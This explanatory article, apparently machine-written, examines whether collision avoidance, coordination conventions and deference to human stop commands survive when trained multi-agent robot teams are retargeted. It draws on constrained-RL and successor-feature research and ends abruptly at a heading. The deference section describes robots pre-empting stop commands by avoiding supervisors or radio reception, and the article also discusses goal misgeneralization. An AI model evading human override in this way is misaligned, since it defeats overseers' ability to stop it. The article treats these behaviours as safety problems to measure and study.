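# Do the safety properties of multi-agent coordination policies survive a change of objective?

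## What it means to give a trained team of agents a new objective

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a drone, or a traffic light controller. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behavior to increase its reward over time. An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to its actions, now usually a neural network. The policies of all the agents in a team form the joint policy.

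Engineers train a team of agents for one objective, and eventually its owner wants another. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, give the example of traffic signals: the intersections and light phases stay the same from day to day, but the goal changes between rush hour and quiet hours. Retargeting means giving a trained system a new objective or a new use, which can range from changing a few numbers in a settings file to shipping the machines to another building. The owner usually has some evidence that the team was safe before the change: it rarely hit anything, its members kept out of each other's way, and it stopped when a person told it to. How much of that evidence still applies depends on what changed and which part of the system produced the safe behavior.

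Suppose a company runs forty delivery robots in a warehouse. They carry goods from shelves to packing stations, share the aisles with human pickers, and stop when a supervisor presses a button. The company trained them together in simulation to deliver as many items per hour as possible. Later it moves a dozen of them to a hospital, where they carry blood samples and linen past patients, visitors and wheeled beds.

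Companies already do roughly this. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on city sidewalks, has bought Diligent Robotics, which makes a hospital robot called Moxi. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, set the goal of "one autonomy stack" for both sidewalks and hospitals. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Serve expects Moxi's experience among doorways, elevators and constant human activity to feed back into its wider fleet, so a change made for hospitals could also reach the sidewalk. PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026) reports that Serve, Palladyne AI and Agility Robotics also sell other companies software built for their own machines. Hospitals are adding routes too, including one in Indiana that extended its specimen robots to an outpatient facility, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals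 More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). Kashani doesn't describe training a fleet jointly, so the Serve case is evidence of commercial pressure but doesn't show what happens to learned coordination.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually model such a team as a stochastic game, a formalism from 1953. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists its five elements: the number of agents N, the possible states of the environment, the actions open to each agent, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. In the warehouse, a state records where every robot and person is, what each robot carries, and which orders are waiting. At each step all the robots choose their actions simultaneously, so none can react to another's choice. The transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probability that their combined choices,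 called the joint action, turn state s into state s′.

That function has to include the whole joint action because the result of each robot's move depends on what the other robots do. For example, two robots will collide at a crossing unless one of them waits.

Real robots also see only part of the state. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) therefore let each agent act on the history of its own partial observations. Each agent tries to maximize its expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The warehouse operator wants a high pick rate, measured in completed order lines per hour.

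A designer can give all agents the same team reward or reward each for its own work, and the choice affects how they behave. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents collecting resources. With a shared reward and a penalty for time, the best plan is to split the area between them. With individual rewards, an agent can gain by first going for the item nearest its partner, even though the whole job then takes longer. This could lead robots to compete for the same aisles. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest but makes it harder to tell which agent's actions earned the reward. If one robot makes a poor move just as another completes a delivery, the team reward is positive and the poor move is reinforced. A dangerous move that happens not to cause a crash can be reinforced in the same way.

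### Three safety properties and how to count violations

Collision avoidance is the easiest of the three to measure. Testers count collisions per robot-hour of operation, or per episode, which is one complete run of the task. Either figure means little without the delivery rate, because a fleet that never leaves its charging stations has no collisions. Collisions also differ in severity, since hitting someone on crutches is worse than bumping a shelf.

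Whether an agent keeps to a convention depends on which agent it is paired with. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) follows an established definition of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, one of many that a group could have settled on. For example, when two robots meet in a narrow aisle, the rule could be that the loaded one backs out or that the empty one does. Either rule works if both robots follow it. Teams often acquire such habits in self-play, where agents train with copies of themselves. The natural measure is the share of encounters with a given partner that end in a failure such as a deadlock, two robots entering at once, or a call for human help. The measure has to specify the partner because a robot may never fail with its own copies but fail in half of its meetings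 with another manufacturer's machine.

Deference means accepting human stop, override or correction commands without acting to avoid or prevent them, so testing it requires two measures. The first is the share of stop commands that the robot obeys within a set time. The second is how often the robot pre-empts commands by keeping them from being issued or received, for example by taking a route that avoids the supervisor or waiting a long time in an elevator without radio reception. The first measure leaves out commands that nobody managed to issue, so it can be 100 percent even when pre-emption is common. One way to detect pre-emption is to run the same task with and without a person who can press the stop button, and compare the robot's route and timing.

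### Four kinds of retargeting

The smallest change is to supply new reward weights at run time. Zhao and Li write the reward as a sum of measured features, each multiplied by a weight. For traffic signals, the features might be throughput, delay and queue length. A policy that takes the weights as an input can serve a new objective immediately, with no change to its network. The weights may be the same for all agents or differ between them, as when a main road and a side road have different priorities at the same hour. This works only for goals that the features can express. If the warehouse engineers never included a feature for passing close to a person, no setting of the weights can directly reward the robots for keeping their distance in a hospital corridor.

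Owners can also recombine stored policies. They keep a library of policies, each trained for an earlier objective, and a selection rule determines which ones the robots follow. The whole team may switch together, or each robot may choose for itself. The robots learn nothing new at this stage, so the method takes little compute, but any safe behavior has to come from the policies already in the library.

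Further training on a new reward changes the network's weights. Behaviors that the new reward does not support may fade, because ordinary updates do nothing to preserve them, so test results from before the change may no longer hold.

Finally, the team may enter a new domain. Shih and colleagues define a domain as the states, actions and transitions of a problem, and they treat a new task as a new reward within the same domain. They treat new partners separately, but for a fleet owner, new partners, a different fleet size and a different building all change the conditions around a policy. The hospital has elevators, porters, a fleet of twelve robots instead of forty, and perhaps robots from another firm. The reward ("deliver on time") could stay exactly the same, and the system would still have a new use.

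A real move to a hospital would probably mix all four. They are worth separating because the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others. For example, a team that copes with new weights in its old building may still be unable to handle elevators.

### When a property survives

To say that safety survives, one has to keep harm apart from reward. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safe MARL, does this by adding two items to the game: a cost function c, which is never negative and which the whole team answers for, and a budget d for each episode. If c is 1 at every collision and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the expected number of collisions. Write J(π) for that total, or for the equivalent rate per hour, when the team follows joint policy π. A safety property survives retargeting if

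J(π′) ≤ d,

where π′ is the joint policy that runs after the change, and the expectation covers the conditions of the new use.

This condition does not depend on the old violation rate. If the limit is one collision per thousand robot-hours, the property survives in a fleet whose rate rises from 0.2 in the warehouse to 0.7 in the hospital, but not in one whose rate rises from 0.9 to 1.1, even though the first fleet's rate rose much more. The limit should be set for the new use, and a hospital may well require 0.1, in which case both fleets fail. Unless the limit also covers single episodes, a fleet can meet it despite many collisions in one afternoon, because weeks with few collisions bring down the average.

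Zero-shot survival, the stronger kind, means that the collision rate stays under the limit from the first hour, with no further training. Survival after adaptation, the weaker kind, requires this only after the team has practiced with the new objective. Collisions during that practice count if they happen among patients, but not if they happen in a simulator, where they hurt nobody.

Training a policy under a cost limit does not guarantee that it will stay within that limit after its objective changes. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method for a single agent, which maximizes return minus λ times the excess of cost over the limit and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. The final λ balances the cost against the reward used in training, and that balance may be wrong for a different reward.

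"Safe" also has another meaning in this literature. Zhao and Li call a way of recombining policies safe if the team's return never falls below that of the best policy in the library. This is a useful performance guarantee, but it limits collisions only as far as they reduce the return, so a team could meet it while hitting people more often.

### Failing at the task and succeeding at the wrong one

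Two hospital robots can both break the collision limit for different reasons. One has never seen a bed, so it misjudges the gap beside one, scrapes the frame, backs up and delivers late. The other drives well but takes the corridor at warehouse speed, because everyone it met in training was a picker who stepped aside. It delivers on time while visitors press themselves against the wall. Researchers call the second pattern goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

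The owner can spot the clumsy robot from ordinary delivery figures because its deliveries are late. The fast robot looks successful until someone counts its near misses. More training on the same delivery reward should help the clumsy robot, but it could make the fast one even faster.

Teams can also fail in a way that is hard to classify as either incompetence or pursuit of the wrong goal. Two robots approaching each other may both be competent and pursuing the right goal, yet collide head-on because one keeps right and the other keeps left.

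### Teammates as part of the environment

When a robot works alone in a building, a new reward changes which actions are worth taking but not their consequences, so what the robot learned about braking distances stays true. In a team, some of what each robot learned stops being true, because it includes how the others behaved under the old reward.

The textbook *Markov* picture, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action, can be recovered for one member of a team by averaging over its teammates:

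Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s).

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies that produce them, and the sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that agent i's own transition function depends on the other agents' policies and changes when those policies change, even in a stationary environment.

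Suppose a robot has learned to cross an intersection without slowing down because robots coming the other way yield 99 times in 100. Each time it meets one there, its risk of collision is 1 percent. The company then changes the other robots' objective to put more weight on urgent deliveries, and they yield only 80 times in 100. The first robot's risk is now 20 percent, even though its policy, its reward and the layout of the warehouse are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the corresponding point that an agent's return can change while its own policy and environment stay fixed.

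Most of the literature treats changes in teammates' behavior as a difficulty of training, when all the agents are learning at once and each has to adapt to the others. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes how changes in teammates' policies alter the dynamics that an agent faces. But *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the difficulty goes away if the others stop learning, because they are then part of a stable environment for the remaining agent. A deployed fleet with frozen policies is in that position. Months of operation without incident are good evidence about that fleet with those teammates, but giving some of its members a new objective can immediately make that evidence out of date.

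### Where a safety property can sit

How much this matters depends on which component produces the safe behavior. In the warehouse system of Krnjaic and colleagues, a learned manager assigns each worker a zone, a learned worker policy picks a location in it, and a conventional route planner computes the path there. Retraining the two learned policies would not change the planner, but the retrained policies could send more vehicles to the same shelf at once, and the planner would then have to handle more close encounters.

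| Where the property sits | What produces the safe behavior | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty or cost limit in training | The policy learned that violations are expensive | The balance between penalty and task reward, and the situations that came up in training |
| Stored policies | A selection rule picks policies that behaved well before | Teammates who still act as they did when the policies were trained |
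| Shared convention | All partners resolve a conflict the same way | Partners with the same habit, and a task in which the habit still works |
| Safety filter outside the policy | A separate component replaces unsafe actions | Working sensors, and a correct model of how the robots and the people around them move |
| Override channel | A person issues a stop command | A command that arrives in time, and a policy that gains nothing by avoiding it |

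## Collision avoidance learned through reward penalties

The simplest way to train robots not to hit things is to subtract points from their reward whenever they do. Suppose the warehouse company takes off 1,000 points for each collision and awards points for fast deliveries. After enough practice in simulation, the robots rarely collide, because careful driving earns the most points under this reward. If the company later changes the points for deliveries, a different way of driving may earn the most, even though the penalty for a collision is still 1,000 points.

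### When a risk is worth taking

A robot can take a blind corner slowly or cut across it. Cutting the corner saves time worth g points and raises the probability of a collision by Δp. If a collision costs c points, the expected reward changes by g − c·Δp, so a robot that maximizes expected reward cuts the corner whenever

g > c·Δp.

With c = 1,000 and Δp = 0.001, the threshold is 1 point. If the time saved is worth 0.8 points, the robot slows down. If the company then promises faster delivery and doubles the value of time, the time saved is worth 1.6 points, and a robot trained on the new reward does not slow down. The penalty is still 1,000 and the corner is as dangerous as before. Halving the penalty to 500 instead would have had the same effect, because only the ratio between the penalty and the value of time matters.

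A penalty therefore puts a price on risk, and a large enough gain will always cover it. The company could raise the penalty to a million, but almost every movement near other robots carries some risk, so at some point the best policy is to stay parked. Engineers have to choose a penalty low enough for the robots to keep working, and ordinary gains can then come close to the threshold. (A safety filter outside the policy avoids this trade by blocking the action whatever it would earn.)

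The rise in the collision rate depends on how many shortcuts fall between the old threshold and the new one. When the value of time doubles, the robots start taking shortcuts that used to be worth between 0.5 and 1 point. If the building has no such shortcuts, the collision rate stays the same. If each robot meets five an hour, each with Δp = 0.001, the fleet has five more collisions per thousand robot-hours, well over the example limit of one per thousand. The company can't tell from its old collision records how many of these shortcuts there are, because the records don't include shortcuts the robots declined.

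In a team, Δp also depends on the other robots. When time carries more weight in the whole fleet's reward, a robot cutting a corner is more likely to meet another cutting it from the other side. If that doubles Δp to 0.002, the threshold rises to 2 points and the shortcut, worth 1.6, is again not worth taking. If robots retrain together, some may therefore cut corners while others hold back, and that mixture is hard to predict from the reward weights alone.

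The robots learn from the outcomes of their actions instead of calculating any of this, which makes rare accidents hard to learn about. A robot that cuts the corner 300 times during training, with a 0.001 risk of collision each time, has about a 74 percent chance of never colliding there. If it never collides, it never receives the penalty, so even a large penalty won't discourage the shortcut. A policy can therefore misjudge a risk even under the reward it was trained on.

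Changing the reward weights doesn't affect how the robots drive until the company retrains the frozen network, unless the network takes those weights as an input.

### A limit in place of a fixed penalty

Choosing c by hand means guessing how many collisions a given penalty will lead to. The alternative is to state the acceptable number and let the training algorithm find the penalty. With J_r for the expected return, J_c for the expected cost and d for the budget, the problem is to

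maximize J_r subject to J_c ≤ d.

Algorithms commonly handle this through a single expression called the Lagrangian:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, does the job of the penalty c. Training alternates between two steps. First the policy changes to increase L. Then λ changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a small step size. If the robots collide more often than the budget allows, λ goes up and collisions cost more in the next round. If they stay under budget, λ goes down and they can drive a little faster.

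Now suppose the company multiplies every delivery reward by k and retrains the policy, but leaves λ at its old value. The policy then maximizes

kJ_r − λ(J_c − d) = k[J_r − (λ/k)(J_c − d)].

The k in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so the team behaves as though the multiplier were λ/k. With k = 2, a multiplier of 1,000 protects people only as well as 500 did before. To get the old policy back, the company has to multiply λ by k too. If k is less than 1, the frozen multiplier is too high and the robots become slower than the limit requires.

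Few real changes multiply every reward by the same number. If a hospital doubles the value of urgent blood samples but not of linen, no single factor corrects λ, and the company has to let λ adjust again during training. That can restore the limit, because the update depends on the measured cost and not on where the reward came from.

The multiplier λ can adapt slowly, though. For the clearance limits of individual robots in its three-dimensional tasks, *SafeDiSTL* caps λ at 2 and updates it with a step size of 0.001, multiplied by the excess cost as a fraction of the budget. If the cost starts at twice the budget and falls from there, λ needs more than a thousand updates to rise from 1 to 2. The team is over its limit in the meantime, which is tolerable in a simulator but not in a corridor with patients. If the new reward requires a multiplier of 3, the cap prevents λ from ever reaching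 it.

Shangding Gu and colleagues adapted two constrained methods to teams, and both build on standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected, and makes actions with a high advantage more likely, with a bound on how far one update can go. MAPPO is the version for teams, and in its basic form it ignores costs. MAPPO-Lagrangian estimates a second advantage for cost and trains on

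A_r − λA_c,

so an action that brings in reward but causes more violations than expected gets less encouragement, or none.

The other method, MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimization), updates the agents one at a time, and each takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. An agent looks for the small policy change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget. If none exists, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost. MACPO recalculates its multipliers at every update, so they don't become outdated when the reward is rescaled, and multiplying all rewards by k leaves the best permitted step unchanged. In theory, each update also keeps the cost within bounds, but *SafeDiSTL* points out that real neural networks lose that guarantee because they learn from samples and approximations.

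Both methods apply the limit only during training. The trained network contains neither λ nor d and does not check the collision rate while the robots operate.

### How well teams keep to the limits they trained for

If a team exceeds its limit under the original objective, there is little safety to preserve when the objective changes. *SafeDiSTL* compares MAPPO, the two constrained methods and its own new method on three simulated tasks, with six training runs for each.

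In the navigation task, four agents pass through gaps in two rows of obstacles to reach a shared destination while staying close enough together to communicate. This means that in the shortest network of links joining all four agents, no link may ever be longer than 3.325 meters. In the transport task, three agents push a package past one, two or three obstacles, keeping it more than 2 centimeters from each one. The figures below are percentages of test episodes.

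| Method | Navigation: stayed connected | Navigation: connected and reached goal | Transport: kept clear of one obstacle | Transport: kept clear of three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| MACPO | 31.25 | 4.43 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 56.64 | 32.81 | 33.4 | 21.2 |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 54.69 | 43.88 | 82.0 | 17.4 |

Constrained training makes a large difference in navigation, where MAPPO almost never kept the agents connected, but even the best method broke the constraint in more than 40 percent of episodes. Staying connected also differs from avoiding collisions, and the experimenters had switched off the separate costs for hitting obstacles in this task. The transport results are closer to the warehouse case and worse for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

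These percentages reflect a stricter standard than the condition J_c ≤ d, which limits only the average cost, so a low figure in the table doesn't prove that the algorithm missed its target. For the same reason, a company can't assume that a system advertised as "trained under a safety constraint" will be free of violations in nearly every run.

The experimenters trained separate policies for each number of obstacles, so the drop from 82.0 to 17.4 percent in the last two columns means that the limit was harder to learn in the more crowded setting, not that a policy failed to cope with something new. If a fleet moves to a busier building and starts breaking its limit, retraining it there may not be enough.

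Part of the difficulty comes from sharing one penalty among several agents. When the package hits an obstacle, only one of the three agents may have been in a position to push it clear, but all three get the same penalty. *SafeDiSTL* uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each agent's action affected the violation, and divides the penalty accordingly. With the same penalty divided equally, the package stayed clear of a single obstacle in 74.4 percent of episodes but reached its goal in only 0.5 percent, because the agents avoided the obstacle mostly by making little progress. With the penalty divided by influence, the package reached its goal in 42.2 percent of episodes.

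Constraints worked almost completely in the third task, where six regions of a city control how many vehicles they let into a shared center that clogs up above a certain number. All three constrained methods cut the time spent above that number to less than 1 percent of what it was under MAPPO. But they also completed fewer trips. MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 42.5 percent as many as MAPPO, MACPO 47.6 percent and the new method 71.4 percent. A city that lost more than a quarter of its completed trips this way would have an obvious reason to raise the weight on them.

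Results from the same task suggest that λ can't be relied on to correct itself. In a variant with equally divided costs, the experimenters updated λ with a fixed step size, and the center spent 0.5 percent as long above its limit as under MAPPO. When they switched to Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size, the center was over its limit for as long as it had been with no constraint. The reward, the cost and the way of dividing it were the same in both runs. In the transport task, after the same switch, the package stayed clear about as often with one obstacle and more often with two or three. Continued training therefore may or may not restore a limit, and the outcome can depend on a setting that the system's buyer is unlikely to ask about.

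None of these teams received a new objective after training, so the results cover only the state from which retargeting would start.

### Removing one penalty and retraining

An older experiment did change the reward. Garg, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Escort Teams via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated robots to escort a valuable payload through a moving crowd. The payload travels in a straight line and can't dodge. The simulation represents people in the crowd as moving disks that steer away from the escorts as pedestrians steer away from each other, so the escorts can protect the payload by getting in people's way.

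The team earned 1 point when the payload reached its goal and lost 1 point for a collision, which also ended the episode. There was a further penalty for letting anyone inside a cordon, a circle with a radius of 5 meters around the payload. At each time step the team lost

0.05 × (1 − distance/5)

for every obstacle inside the circle, with the distance in meters. A single obstacle halfway to the payload costs 0.025 points per step. After 40 steps, which is eight seconds, that adds up to as much as the penalty for a collision.

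Garg and colleagues then removed the cordon penalty and trained a team on the rest of the reward. The new team got the payload through without a collision more often, with a success rate up to 26 percent better than the original team's, but it protected the cordon at most 12 percent as well. Maps of the situations that each network rated as good or bad suggest why. The original escorts avoided pushing obstacles into the cordon, while the new ones had no strong preference about that as long as the obstacles missed the payload.

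The escorts had been trading off two kinds of protection, and once one no longer counted toward the reward, the team did better at the other. Similarly, a company could remove the penalty hospital robots receive for passing close to people because it slows deliveries. The robots might then collide no more often than before, or even less often, while routinely passing close to patients. An evaluation that counted only collisions would record this as an improvement.

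The experiment is small, and both percentages are the best or worst case across several team sizes. The experiment also removed a penalty completely, whereas most owners would change a weight. Garg and colleagues compare two finished policies, so their results show what behavior each reward eventually produces, but not how quickly an established behavior fades when training resumes.

### Policies that take the reward weights as input

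A developer can avoid retraining by training a single network for many rewards in advance. The reward weights change from episode to episode, and the network receives them as part of its input. Successor features do something similar with a library of stored policies.

The largest published example for driving is probably *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians together in a simulator called Gigaflow. Up to 150 agents share each simulated world, all controlled by copies of one network. Each agent gets its own random reward weights at the start of an episode, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometers over a full training run.

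This addresses two problems. The network has already practiced with objectives like the new one, as long as the new weights lie within the range used in training. The agents also learn not to depend on considerate teammates, because each can see only its own weights. To make the traffic even less predictable, the simulator leaves up to 5 percent of agents occasionally unable to see other vehicles and makes up to 10 percent brake hard for no reason. A car trained this way has encountered many drivers who don't yield, unlike the robot that learned to cross an intersection because others yield 99 times in 100.

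But the range of weights includes reckless driving by design. In Gigaflow, a collision at speed v, in meters per second, costs

α + 0.1v,

and the simulator draws α at random between 0 and 3. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. At 10 meters per second, a collision therefore costs between 1 and 4 points, depending on α. At walking pace, about 1 meter per second, it costs between 0.1 and 3.1, so the price at the cautious end is 31 times the price at the reckless end. With α at 0, a slow vehicle would gain from any maneuver that raised its chance of reaching the goal by more than ten percentage points for each collision it caused, leaving aside any later reward that a collision forfeits. Delivery robots spend most of their time at about that speed.

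Cusumano-Towner and colleagues confirm the same kind of effect for traffic lights. When they lowered the weight on red lights, the policy became more likely to run them in pursuit of its other goals, with no change to the network. To keep the agents from running lights when the weight is high, they limited g, the gain from running one, in the inequality g > c·Δp. The agents discount future rewards, so a longer wait increases that gain, and the simulator therefore never shows a red light for more than 10 seconds. The trained agents still waited at much longer red lights in outside benchmarks, so in this case the behavior persisted without the short lights that had made waiting worthwhile.

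Gigaflow's best-known safety figure is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or about 3 million kilometers, between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested only one setting of the weights for this figure, which put safety first for every vehicle. They also made the conditions easier than in training by reducing the traffic to 50 vehicles, removing the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, using ordinary traffic lights, letting the network make 15 decisions a second and making vehicles appear 10 centimeters larger on each side than they were. The figure is good evidence that the network can drive very safely in simulation among other safe drivers, but it doesn't apply to a fleet whose owner has turned α down or to a careful car surrounded by hurried ones.

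An appendix to the same paper measures how the weights affect the car's path, but not how they affect incidents. The researchers drew 200 random settings, ran each one through recorded traffic scenes and checked which weights explained most of the differences between the resulting paths. A preference for one side of the lane had the strongest effect, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. Weights for lane keeping and comfort made up most of the rest of the top six, which did not include the collision weight. This may only be because few of the scenes forced a choice between speed and risk. A weight that has little effect on the path in ordinary traffic can still strongly affect what the car does when someone steps out at a blind corner.

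Later work has made this kind of control more practical but has not filled the gap. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in a similar way, with more varied roads and hazards. They tested one network on two benchmarks, adjusting its inputs for each, including the reward weights, without retraining it. On ordinary city scenes it scored 99.02 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault. On 335 unusual scenes, with accident sites, roadworks and people stepping into the road, it scored 95.5. Because the scenes and the settings changed together, the difference is only weak evidence about the effect of the weights, and the paper reports no collision rates for different weights.

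*TerraZero* fixes some penalties during training, which is useful for an owner who wants certain behavior to stay the same. The collision weight for vehicles again varies between 0 and 3, but running a red light always loses 3 points plus a speed-dependent amount, and crossing a stop line always loses 5. A goal earns 1 point, so reaching a single goal sooner can never make up for running a light. Because those two penalty weights never varied, the network had no chance to learn to respond to them, so an owner has no working control for lowering them. It's a little odd that the designers protected the traffic rules but left the collision penalty adjustable, although varied risk tolerance does give the agents more kinds of drivers to practice against. The protection ends if someone retrains the network with goals worth 10 points.

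Measuring how the incident rate depends on the weights would not cost much. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometers an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, at less than $5 per million kilometers. At one incident every 3 million kilometers, a tester would need about 30 million kilometers to see ten incidents, which would take roughly four hours and $150. The safety test used 15 decisions a second, compared with only about three in training, so a day and several hundred dollars per setting is more realistic. Riskier settings would take less time and money because incidents would come sooner. Repeating the test with α at several values between 3 and 0, and with cautious and hurried vehicles mixed together, would show where a fleet exceeds its limit.

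## Recombining policies that were trained for other objectives

An owner without a network trained on a range of reward weights will often have a few policies, each trained for an earlier objective. For a single robot, recombining these policies is mathematically guaranteed to earn at least as high a return as any one of them alone, but that guarantee can fail for a team.

### How one robot reuses its old policies

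Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, combined two ideas to make this work. The method starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of features,

r = φ · w,

where φ lists what happens in one step, such as a delivery or a close pass to a person, and w lists what each of these is worth. The successor features of a policy π are

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

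where φ₀, φ₁ and so on are the features at successive steps. They predict how much of each feature will add up, with later steps counting for less, if the robot takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the expected return:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

The weights do not appear in ψ, so the owner can calculate an old policy's value under a new objective without running it again. Suppose a robot makes 10 deliveries and 4 close passes under a fast policy, and 7 deliveries and 1 close pass under a careful one. If the warehouse gives a delivery 1 point and a close pass −0.2, the fast policy is worth 9.2 and the careful one 6.8. If the hospital changes the weight on close passes to −2, the fast policy is worth 2 and the careful one 5.

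The second idea, generalized policy improvement, is a rule for choosing actions. At every step, the robot computes the value of each possible action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It might follow the fast policy in an empty aisle and the careful one near people. Barreto and colleagues proved that, from any state, this rule earns at least as much reward as the best stored policy. This is because each action is at least as good as switching permanently to the best stored policy, and the robot has the same option again at the next step.

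The proof allows for errors in the stored values. If they are off by up to ε, the return can fall short by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ is 0.95. A second theorem limits how far the robot's return can fall below that of a policy trained for the new objective, and that limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones. In a simulated test, an agent collected objects in four rooms over 250 tasks, and the objects' rewards changed between tasks. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies.

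All of this requires the environment to stay the same. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot working alone, but not for one in a team, because its environment includes the other robots.

### Two ways to recombine a team

The obvious extension is to let each agent apply the rule to its own library, which Zhao and Li call independent composition. Research on traffic signals already uses this approach. *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement* (de Almeida, Alegre and Bazzan, 2024) applies generalized policy improvement to a network that has to serve both vehicles and pedestrians. The alternative is synchronized composition, in which the team switches together to the stored joint policy with the highest value in the current state.

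Independent composition is far more flexible than synchronized composition. With four stored policies and twelve robots, it allows about 16.8 million combinations instead of four. A hospital that wants some robots to hurry and others to take care may find that no stored joint policy does this.

But letting each agent choose separately can leave the team worse off than any policy it already had. Suppose robots A and B meet at a crossing and have two stored joint policies. Under one, A goes first and earns 10 points while B earns 6, for a total of 16. Under the other, B goes first and earns 9 points while A earns 6, for a total of 15. If each robot chooses the policy that earns it the most, each picks the one in which it goes first. Both enter the crossing and block each other, so neither delivers anything.

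Each robot earns points only for its own deliveries, so the rewards the company wrote are fully separable and don't conflict. The stored values are wrong because A's 10 points came from runs in which B waited, and B no longer waits.

Zhao and Li prove the same point with a two-step example in which each agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and the second step depends on whether their first choices matched. Agent 1 chooses 0 because the stored value of that choice is 134 points, which is correct if agent 2 chooses 1. But agent 2 also chooses 0, and agent 1 ends up with 93. The team earns 268 in total, compared with 287 for its best stored policy and 321 for the best possible plan. Zhao and Li describe this result as worse than every policy in the library, but the other stored policy earns only 213. The example therefore shows only a return below the best stored policy, which is a weaker result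 than that of the crossing example above.

Synchronized composition avoids this problem because each robot's teammates always behave as they did when the values were measured. Zhao and Li prove that, under any dynamics, its return is at least as high as that of every stored joint policy if the stored values are correct for the new objective.

### When separate choices keep the guarantee

Independent composition regains the guarantee if two requirements hold. First, agents choosing separately can arrive at the best joint action. This requirement fails if the best plan is for exactly one of two robots to enter an aisle and either will do, because neither can tell from its own values whether to enter. Second, the stored values are still correct for the recombined team.

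The second requirement holds if no agent's movements depend on what the others do and each agent's reward depends only on its own state and actions. Robots that share aisles don't meet this condition, and neither do traffic signals, because a queue at one intersection can back up into the next.

Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, met the same difficulty when they kept the reward fixed and gave one agent new teammates, which made its stored successor features invalid. Their method values each action by the agent's own contribution to the team reward. This should make the teammates' behavior matter less, but they note that improvement is still not guaranteed. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, adds that restoring the guarantee would require re-evaluating every stored policy with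 the new team, which takes many samples. For a fleet owner, that would remove much of the saving that made recombination attractive.

For the first requirement, Zhao and Li propose a test on the new weights that doesn't involve running the team. Take two robots that can each enter an aisle or hold back. For each feature, add its value when both enter to its value when neither does, then subtract its values when only A enters and when only B enters. The result, Δφ, is positive if acting alike produces more of that feature than acting differently. The weights pass if

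w₁Δφ₁ + w₂Δφ₂ + … ≥ 0

in every such comparison. The weights that pass form a cone, meaning that multiplying all of them by the same positive number never changes the result.

Suppose one robot can deliver 1 item from the aisle, but two together can deliver 2.5 because some items need two carriers. Then Δφ for deliveries is 2.5 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. A close pass happens only if both robots enter, so its Δφ is 1. With the warehouse weights of 1 and −0.2, the weighted sum is 0.3, which meets the condition. With the hospital weights of 1 and −2, it is −1.5, which does not. The best plan in the hospital is for only one robot to enter.

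However, the test has limited use. Its proof covers only teams whose total value splits into a separate amount for each agent, and for those teams the sum is always zero, so every set of weights passes. The test also assumes that a choice matters only through the features of the current step. In the two-step example, each agent's features depend only on its own action, so any weights pass, but the team still loses 19 points because its first choices led to a different second step. A certificate could treat a failed test as a warning, but a pass would need separate evidence about how the robots affect one another's movements.

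### What happened in SFWorld

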